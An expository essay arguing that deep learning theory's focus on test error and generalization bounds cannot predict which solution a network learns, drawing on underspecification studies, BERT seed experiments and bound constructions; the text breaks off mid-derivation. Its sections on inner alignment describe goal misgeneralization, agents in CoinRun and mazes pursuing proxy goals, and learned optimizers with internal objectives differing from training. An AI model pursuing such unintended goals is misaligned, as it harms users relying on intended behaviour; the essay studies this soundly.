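# Has deep learning theory asked the wrong question? Test error, convergence and the prediction of what networks learn

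## What theories of learning set out to predict, and what inner alignment needs predicted

Deep learning theory uses mathematics to study what artificial neural networks can compute, why training them succeeds, and how well they perform on new data. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. The field's classical results concern the error a network makes on its training examples and the error it makes on new examples of the same kind. Some researchers in AI safety hold that these are the wrong quantities for their purposes. Hoogland (2023) makes this criticism bluntly in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*. Two networks can match on both kinds of error and still act differently in situations unlike anything in their training, which is where safety researchers most want to know what a system will do.

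### Training, test error and solutions

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a physics-like "learning mechanics" and lists four ingredients of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. In a network that sorts e-mail into spam and legitimate mail, the architecture is a formula with blanks that the weights fill. The data are about a hundred thousand messages, each correctly labeled. The task is to minimize the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples.

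The learning rule is gradient descent. The computer starts from random weights and calculates, for each one, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L the training loss and η the step size. The engineers choose what counts as a good score, and gradient descent finds weights that score well without anyone writing down a rule for recognizing spam.

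A network can reach a low training loss just by storing the answers, so engineers hold some examples back and check the network on those. The check estimates the *test error*, the average error of a trained model on new inputs from the same source as its training data (statisticians call it population risk). For the spam filter, the source is the stream of mail from which the training messages came. If a new kind of fraud appears next year, there will be a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs the filter trained on and those it now receives, and the earlier test error won't guarantee how well the filter handles the new mail.

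A network's *solution* is what it has learned. Seen from outside, the solution is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including those nobody has tried. Inside the network, it consists of features and an algorithm. Features are properties of the input that the network computes along the way, such as whether a message contains a link. The algorithm is the steps by which the network gets from features to an answer. Two networks can compute the same function by different algorithms, much as one pupil multiplies on paper while another has memorized the table.

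The algorithm a network has learned matters for two reasons, even if we care only about behaviour. Nobody can check the network's behaviour on every input, but someone who understood the algorithm could work out what the network does on inputs never tried. Further training also starts from the weights, so two networks that behave identically now can behave differently after more training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, point out that one of two such networks may need far less new data than the other to learn a new task.

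### Three kinds of theorem

Theorists usually divide deep learning theory into three parts. Approximation theory studies which functions a network of a given shape can represent with the best possible weights. Optimization theory studies whether gradient descent reaches a low training loss, and how fast. A *convergence guarantee* is a theorem that it will, usually within a stated number of steps. Generalization theory studies how well the trained network performs on new data. Its typical result is a *generalization bound*, a theorem that limits how far test error can exceed training error.

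The division is old and still in daily use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes it as the starting point of a whole monograph, and *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) notes that researchers often study the three parts separately. They do fit together, though. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) splits a network's error into an approximation, a statistical and an optimization part, and in its standard form the split reads:

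excess test error ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

The left side is the gap between the test error of the trained network and the lowest test error that any function could have. Approximation error is the part of that gap that would remain even with the best network of the given shape. Statistical error is the largest difference, over all networks of that shape, between error on the training sample and error on the source. Optimization error is the difference between the training loss that gradient descent reached and the lowest one available. The factor of two is there because error on the sample can be too low for the trained network and too high for the best network.

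All three terms contribute to a single number. If theorists could prove that every term on the right is zero, they would have completed the classical programme and shown that the network has the lowest possible test error.

### Inner alignment and inductive bias

*Inner alignment* is the problem of making the goals a trained system acquires match the objective it was trained on. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, where they applied it more narrowly to networks that search through possible plans and rank them by an internal objective. Gradient descent selects such a network because it scores well on the training objective, but the network's internal objective may be different. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want.

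In their thought experiment, an agent in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first goal walks to a door, while an agent with the second walks just as skilfully to a red object. The second agent shows *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays capable under distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Researchers have since trained real agents that fail this way, most famously in the video game CoinRun.

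Both goals earn the full reward, so the reward cannot determine which one the network learns. That depends on the *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The part of the inductive bias that comes from the training procedure itself, and not from any explicit penalty, is the *implicit bias*.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a small example to show how much learning depends on this bias. The task is to learn a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, given that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x. But g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well, because the added product is zero at all three points. At the input 0,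 f gives 0 and g gives 9. Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, each with nineteen possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Any method that picks one of them relies on a preference that did not come from the data.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against the old questions takes five lines.

1. The classical theory of learning set out to predict training loss and test error.
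2. Many different solutions have the same training loss and the same test error.
3. Some of these solutions behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.
4. Inner alignment depends on how a system behaves on such inputs.
5. So a perfect answer to the classical questions would not settle whether a system is inner-aligned.

The core step, that equal test error leaves room for different behaviour, has a very short proof.

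*Let f and g give the same output on every input that the training source can produce; then on each example from that source they make the same error.*

*Test error is the average of those errors, so f and g have equal test error, and any statement about test error alone that holds for f also holds for g.*

Suppose that, of the nineteen numbers, the source produces only 4, 8 and 11. Then f and g both have zero test error, and more data from that source cannot distinguish them. They still disagree on the other sixteen inputs, because 19 is prime and the added product is zero nowhere else. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes the same point about trained networks, noting that two internal mechanisms can agree on everything the training source produces, in which case a held-out test from that source cannot tell them apart.

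Reizinger and colleagues, who published the closest version of this argument, tested it on a small language model. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model beginnings like *abaa*, which break the second rule and so never occur in the training source. A model can still follow the first rule by adding two b's. The trained model completed 43.7% of such prompts with matching counts, averaged over 20 runs, while an untrained one never did. The researchers also trained one model with additional helpful examples and another with poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the rule-breaking prompts varied widely, so even a perfect test score doesn't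 determine how a model behaves on such prompts. Because the extra examples were meant to change the models' behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training runs differ.

The proof needs inputs that the source can never produce, but a source such as the text of the internet can arguably produce almost anything, if only very rarely. Two models that differ anywhere then differ in test error too, though the difference may be too small to be useful. Reizinger and colleagues show this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples given in the prompt. Within a standard mathematical model of text, they start from a predictor that has this ability and alter it only on a few sequences that end in such a prompt, swapping the most likely answer with the runner-up. Long prompts of this form are so rare that the change in test loss can be as small as one likes,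 yet the altered predictor gets those answers wrong. Their proof establishes that such a predictor exists, but leaves open whether gradient descent would ever find it.

Suppose we know that an assistant's test error is exactly 0.1%, and it handles ten million requests a day from the same source as the test. It will get about 10,000 of them wrong each day. The test error determines how many failures to expect, but not which requests will fail or what the assistant will do when it fails. The failures might be spread at random, or they might all fall on one kind of request. If each failure counts as one, 10,000 clumsy sentences give the same test error as 10,000 deleted files. We could weight errors by the harm they do, but someone would have to recognize the harmful cases in advance and collect enough of them to measure.

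Training might not find the intended behaviour even if better data removed the ties and gave it strictly the lowest loss. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use a result from statistics to argue that Bayesian inference can still favour a simpler, slightly less accurate solution while the data are limited. They offer this as a proof of concept, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and the result may not carry over.

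The historical premise is the most open to challenge. It fits the classical core of the field, which the inequality above sums up, but it misrepresents much recent work. Zhao lists what preference the training algorithm imposes on the outcome as one of the subject's organizing questions, and devotes chapters to distribution shift and to the internal mechanisms of networks.

### What follows from it, and what does not

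This argument shows only that the old question was wrong for this purpose. A test error is exactly what the owner of a spam filter needs if they want to know how it will do on tomorrow's mail and expect that mail to resemble today's. But someone who wants to know what a system will do in circumstances its training never covered needs something else, as the two-line proof shows.

Even if deep learning theory has asked the wrong question, it doesn't follow that a better one exists. "What will the network do on unfamiliar inputs?" is too vague to answer with a theorem, because unfamiliar inputs have nothing in common except that they are missing from the training data. A usable question would have to be about a specific property of the trained network, such as the algorithm it runs or the goal it pursues. Researchers would have to be able to define and measure that property, and it would have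 to determine how the network behaves beyond the training data.

One of Levine's open problems gives a reason to doubt the still stronger claim that asking the better question is enough to get predictions. In a one-dimensional version of the coin game, two policies fit the training data perfectly but behave differently later, and the problem is to find the probability that a two-layer network ends up with the wrong one. For linear policies, a theorem shows that the outcome depends on how the input encodes the scene and not on the random starting weights. For ordinary networks of finite width, Levine writes that the problem is open even at width two. The question is precise and about the right thing, but the mathematics needed to answer it for these networks is missing. In other cases, the gap might be in the concepts, or in what is known about the structure of the data.

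The nine cases below range from networks with identical test scores to fine-tuned language models. They test the second and third claims, that someone found a better question and that asking it was enough to predict what a network would do.

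## Networks with the same test score that behave differently

Two networks with the same test error can behave differently on inputs outside the test set, but ordinary training may not produce such pairs. Researchers can check by training the same network many times and changing only the *random seed*, the number from which the computer generates every random choice in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the runs reach the same test score but differ on unusual inputs, the architecture, data and task did not determine which solution the network learned.

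### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran this experiment on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it 100 times, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrower task, here deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same training set, MNLI. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

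The 100 models were almost interchangeable on held-out examples from MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and each pair of models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. In MNLI, pairs that share many words tend to have that answer. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and the models' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Their accuracy on all the HANS pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer ranged from 5% to 55%.

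Blind guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these models had only a weak grasp of the grammar. Results in the other five main categories of HANS were fairly consistent across seeds. Every model scored 4% or less when the first sentence was passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second wrongly reversed the roles ("The student stopped the doctor").

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the training loss has many minima and that small accidents determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues later found support for this. The models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and the models that failed them lie in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

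The test scores may not really have been equal, since a finite test set can hide differences between models or create them by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates luck from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller size, which McCoy and colleagues had used, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation from real differences was only 0.21 points. The 15% of seeds that did best on one held-out set beat the average on another by only 0.09 points. For the larger BERT, real differences had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 2.24 points for the measured error rate, so equal test scores can't be assumed for that model and task.

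### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this phenomenon in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models with about the same test error. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data contain a misleading clue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs has to use the ink to get the lowest possible test error. Every training run should then go wrong in the same way. When a procedure is underspecified, a sound model can have test error as low as a flawed one, and training may return either.

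Their simplest example comes from epidemiology and has no neural network in it. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S the number of people still susceptible, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore reveal only this difference. Take β = 0.3 with D = 10, and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early case counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which comes to about 30% for one pair and 4.5% for the other. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value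 of D from which the fitting started.

They then looked for the same effect in large image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger network, 30 times from a single set of pretrained weights. The tests on unusual images included ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the runs, in percent, and the standard deviation.

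| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

In each network's worst case, the spread was about twenty times as large as on ordinary photographs. This is striking for BiT, because its runs shared pretrained weights and so had less room to differ. On ObjectNet, which uses undamaged pictures, the spread was only about twice the ordinary level for ResNet-50 and five times for BiT.

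McCoy and colleagues had guessed that BERT would vary even more if someone repeated its pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a large BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. Test accuracy again stayed within about a point, while accuracy on HANS varied widely, both between the five copies and among the fine-tuned versions of each. The rank correlation between a model's MNLI score and its HANS score was 0.07, so test scores were almost no help in picking which of the 100 models would do best on HANS.

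The effect can also be calculated for one simple network, f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, W is a matrix of random weights, and training adjusts only θ. As the number of neurons, the number of examples and the dimension of the input grow in proportion, two networks with independently drawn W have indistinguishable test errors, yet the functions they compute differ almost as much as that error allows. For either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged. So theorists can prove results about behaviour under distribution shift, at least for a network whose features stay fixed during training.

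### The agents that ran past the coin

A wrong solution can be the same from run to run. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and became good at the game. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

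An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

An agent that had learned to run to the right would behave the same in these tests as one that had learned to run to the wall at the end. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The network that chose the moves and the critic had therefore learned different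 substitutes for the coin.

The researchers also offer a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing a wrong goal or is merely incompetent. They calculate p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ through the new environment, averaged over agents with many possible goals. They also calculate p_dev(τ), the path's probability averaged over "devices", which are fixed rules that map what the agent sees to an action. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). On scripted paths in a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a path that headed for the goal's old location, and 7% to one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The researchers admit that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

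The behaviour was consistent across random seeds. As with the red doors in the maze, the training levels were compatible with more than one goal, yet the agents kept learning the same one. Differences between seeds are therefore good evidence of underspecification, but their absence doesn't show that the data alone determined what the network learned, let alone that it learned what its designers intended. Levine's theorem about linear policies in the one-dimensional coin game supports this, since the starting weights make no difference there either.

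Changing the training levels did change what the agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, far more agents learned to go for it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But varying the reward's position isn't always enough. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around the top right corner, so that heading straight for the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. The agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

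### How the data tip the balance

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied the influence of data more closely by training small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. In English the main auxiliary verb moves to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn this grammatical rule, or it could learn a shortcut and move the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions fit both rules, and a model that learned either one scores 100% on the ordinary test. The rules give different results on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the shortcut turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences like that, a model with the grammatical rule still scores 100%, but a model with the shortcut scores 0%.

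As a side task, the models also learned to copy statements word for word. Qin and colleagues varied only the statements to be copied, and trained 50 models on each version, each from a different random seed. None of the 50 models learned the grammatical rule when no copied statement had a clause between its subject and verb (like "who doesn't sing" in the example). When every copied statement had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the rule. Every model in both groups scored perfectly on the ordinary test.

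These extra examples work indirectly. Copying a statement doesn't involve choosing which verb to move, so none of them contradicts the shortcut. But when a clause separates a verb from its subject, a model predicts the verb better by tracking the sentence's structure than by tracking word order, and it can then use that structure for questions too. A developer who looked only at the question data would have had no reason to expect one rule over the other.

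With a mixture of both kinds of statement, the result depended on the random seed. Even when only 10% of the copied statements were of the simpler kind, the runs that stabilized ended with accuracy near either 100% or 0% on the telling sentences. In the other runs, that accuracy kept swinging up and down over 300,000 training steps while ordinary test accuracy stayed steady, so the rule such a model follows depends partly on when its developers stop training.

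The variety of the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five sentence structures, the models applied the grammatical rule to structures they had seen but could not extend it to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar split in arithmetic. Many copies of a model were trained on addition with different random seeds, then tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the copies fell into one group that did well and another that did badly. This could explain some of the sudden jumps in ability that researchers report as models grow. If the small model happens to come from the weak group and the next size up from the strong one, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although another pair of seeds would show a smooth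 improvement.

All of these models are small by today's standards, and Qin and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to larger ones. Pretraining a frontier language model 50 times to see how much the outcomes vary would be prohibitively expensive, but fine-tuning is cheap enough to repeat, including the kind of narrow fine-tuning that makes some language models broadly harmful.

### Do separately trained networks end up alike?

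Other evidence suggests that networks become more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that separately trained networks, including those for images and those for text, are converging on similar internal representations. Simon and colleagues count shared representations among the universal phenomena that give them hope of a scientific theory of deep learning. Some separately trained image generators produce nearly identical pictures.

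Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that how strongly networks appear to converge depends on the choice of similarity measure. The order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, so researchers can't compare two networks neuron by neuron. Instead, they compare how each network arranges the same set of inputs. They might check whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, or whether the distances between all the inputs follow the same pattern. If one network places four inputs at 1, 2, 4 and 10 on a line and another places them at 1, 2, 4 and 100, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the distances are very different.

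How much networks differ also depends on the level at which they are described. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the circuits inside language models. Tigges and colleagues found that the high-level mechanisms stay the same across model sizes and stages of training, while the neurons involved keep changing. Other teams have found that even the high-level mechanisms vary, and that how models handle edge cases varies with them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that the features identified by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity down into readable features, depend on the autoencoders' own random start.

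Even strong convergence in representations wouldn't determine how a network behaves. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models started from the same BERT weights, and therefore the same representations, yet after fine-tuning some relied on word overlap far more than others. Two networks can both represent who did what to whom while only one uses that information. Similarity and variation can also coexist for a simpler reason, because training on the same data pushes networks to agree on inputs like those data but constrains them less on other inputs.

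### A distribution over solutions

Where the seed decides, the question "which solution will this network learn?" has no single answer until someone names the seed. Once they do, the answer is fixed, give or take some computer hardware that adds randomness of its own, but in general the only known way to get it is to run the training. Before training, the most that a theory can offer is a probability for each solution:

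p(s) = the share of seeds for which training ends in solution s

given the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. When every seed leads to the same place, as in CoinRun or in the question task without embedded clauses, one solution has a probability of 1 and the theory can simply name it.

Averaging over seeds hides this distribution. If half of the question-forming models follow the grammatical rule and half follow the shortcut, their average accuracy on the sentences that distinguish the two is 50%, even though no model scores 50%. As Biderman and colleagues point out, researchers who average this way are choosing to treat the differences between seeds as noise. For inner alignment, those differences may be what needs explaining.

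The epidemic model is a simple case with a full answer. D'Amour and colleagues drew the starting value of D from different distributions and got different distributions of forecasts. The equations explain why, since the early data determine only β − 1/D and the starting point determines the rest. For a neural network, a theorist would have to know which solutions are available and what share of random starting weights leads to each. Qin and colleagues investigated those shares by experiment, for one task in which they already knew both rules.

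Experiments alone are a slow way to find rare solutions. Suppose that a developer trains 50 models and none of them learns a harmful goal. If the true probability of a harmful goal were 5.8%, this result would still occur about one time in twenty, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ruling out probabilities above 0.1% to the same standard would take about 3,000 training runs, none of which produced a harmful goal. A theory that predicted the distribution of solutions could replace most of those runs, but a developer who trains a single large model would still have to examine it to find out which solution it learned. McCoy and colleagues could do that for BERT because HANS already existed, and its designers had known which shortcuts to look for.

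## Bounds on test error

Proving a generalization bound is easier than predicting which solution a network will learn. The bound is an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, such as "at most six percentage points, with 95% confidence". For large neural networks, these bounds long exceeded 100%, which made them uninformative, and researchers still disagree about how far newer bounds have fixed this.

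### How a bound works

Suppose someone chooses a classifier before looking at any data and then checks it on n independent examples from the source. Its error on this sample will probably be close to its test error, for the same reason that opinion polls work. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the test error exceeds the sample error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, the chance is at most 0.7%.

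A trained network is different because training picked it for doing well on these same examples. If a million people each guess the outcome of 20 coin flips, one of them will probably get every flip right, but that record doesn't help predict how they will do on the next flip. A bound therefore has to allow for how many networks training could have chosen from.

Suppose the trained network compresses to K bits under a scheme that the researchers fixed before they saw the data. The bound then follows in four steps.

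1. A file of K bits can take 2^K forms, so at most 2^K networks compress to that size.
2. For each of these networks, the chance of a gap of t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
3. The chance that at least one of them has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2^K · e^(−2nt²).
4. Set this sum equal to a small number δ and solve for t.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then:

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

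For K = 10,000 bits, n = 1,000,000 examples and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the root is √(6,934 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.059. The test error is therefore at most 5.9 percentage points above the training error. Raising the confidence barely changes this limit, which still rounds to 5.9 points when δ is one in a billion. Halving the limit takes four times as many examples or a file about a quarter of the size.

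For a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits without compression, the formula gives a gap of 333 percentage points on the same million examples. Since no error can exceed 100%, this is a *vacuous bound*, meaning that it excludes nothing.

### Networks that fit random labels

The third step covers all 2^K networks at once, so the guarantee holds for whichever one training produces. This is called *uniform convergence*, which means that, with high probability, training error and test error are close for every function in a class simultaneously. Most classical bounds rely on it and differ in how they measure the size of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely functions in the class can match labels chosen by coin flips.

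Neural networks are an enormous class by either measure. Their VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights, so these bounds are vacuous (they exclude nothing) until there are as many examples as weights. On the 55,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, 72 neurons in the first layer are enough to make the bound vacuous (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*).

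An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) undermined the hope that ordinary training used only a small, simple part of this class. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in two standard image collections with a random one, then trained ordinary networks on the result without adjusting the training settings. The accuracies below, in percent, come from runs without explicit penalties or other measures against overfitting.

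| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.5 | 59.8 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100 | 85.8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100 | 9.8 | 10 |

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. When the images were assigned random categories, the network learned the assigned category for 95.2% of them. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Networks could also fit images of pure noise.

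*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why networks' ability to fit random labels is a problem for the classical account. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. Nobody can predict random labels, so the test error would be high, and with a small gap the training error would be high too. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the training error was zero and the gap was 90 points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the learning rule is the same for true and random labels, so it must allow for that gap even when the labels are true.

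The same reasoning also applies to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing a single training example can change the trained model. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the run that learned something from the one that learned nothing.

Explicit penalties didn't make the old account work either. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, however, an older network called AlexNet could no longer fit random labels once it had weight decay. Networks without any such technique still generalized far better than chance, so these techniques could not be the main reason networks generalize.

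### Bounds that grew with more data

The obvious response was to measure the particular network that training had produced. A network that fits true labels might have smaller weights, or separate the categories more cleanly, than one that fits random labels. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and separately Neyshabur and colleagues, proved bounds of this kind. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Neyshabur's version limits the gap to

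(B · d · √h / (γ√n)) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance from the starting weights)

Here B is the largest size of an input, d is the number of layers and h is their width. The spectral norm of a layer is the most it can stretch an input. The margin γ is how far the score for the correct category exceeds the next highest score. The √n in the denominator suggests that the bound should tighten with more data.

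Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how test error and both bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after each example, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), while both bounds rose in proportion to n^0.68 or faster. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%. The bounds rose because the product of spectral norms in the numerator grew roughly in proportion to n, faster than the √n in the denominator. The problem was less severe with larger batches, so it depends on the training settings. But where the bounds rise as test error falls, they can't explain why more data improves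 the network.

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this problem comes from uniform convergence itself, not from the choice of norm. They proved it in a simple case that uses a linear classifier instead of a neural network.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input in two parts. The first part is the signal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is a vector z of D random numbers, drawn independently of the label from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. D is much larger than n, and the squared length of z is about 32.

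The classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example. The final weights are 2nu on the signal and y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ on the noise, so the classifier has learned the signal but also memorized a sum of the training noise.

- *On a new example*, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y, because u · u = 1/n. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the memorized noise and contributes very little. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, this stray contribution has a standard deviation of about 1, and the classifier gets about one new example in 25,000 wrong.
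- *On a training example*, the noise lines up with its own copy in the weights and adds about 32y. The total is about 36y, so the classifier is right.
- *On a training example with the noise reversed*, from z to −z, the signal still contributes 4y but the noise contributes about −32y. The total is about −28y, so the classifier is wrong, and it is wrong on every such example.

A bell curve is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence allows theorists to set aside a small fraction δ of all possible data sets. On each of the rest, every classifier that training might produce must have a sample error close to its test error. If δ is at most a quarter, some data set and its reversed version will both remain, whichever data sets are set aside. The classifier trained on the original has a test error near zero but an error of 100% on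 the reversed version. Any uniform convergence bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between sample error and test error, even if it covers only the classifiers that training actually produces.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real two-layer network trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified every one. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and intricate close to the training examples.

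The classifier in the linear example fails on the reversed inputs. This adds very little to its test error, because new inputs are almost never of this kind, but a uniform convergence bound must include it. The bound is therefore useless for estimating the classifier's average performance, partly because it reflects a real weakness that hardly shows in the average.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof has limits. It covers only two-sided bounds, the kind existing techniques produce, which limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. It doesn't rule out successful bounds for networks trained with weight decay. It also shows failure only in particular constructed settings, so bounds could still work on the networks people use.

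### Bounds below 100%

One such bound already existed, and it comes from a small change to the derivation for K bits. That derivation gave each of the 2^K networks an equal share of the failure probability δ. Theorists can instead give network h the share P(h)δ, where P, called the prior, is any list of probabilities fixed before seeing the data. The term K ln 2 then becomes ln(1/P(h)), so networks with higher prior probability get tighter bounds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal shares give the textbook bound. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single networks to probability distributions over networks.

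Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes to get the first bounds below 100% for trained networks with far more weights than examples. They bounded the error of a whole cloud of networks, by adding fresh random noise to the weights each time the network classified an image. If a network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, then nobody needs to know those weights precisely, and an imprecise description takes fewer bits. In its simpler form the bound is

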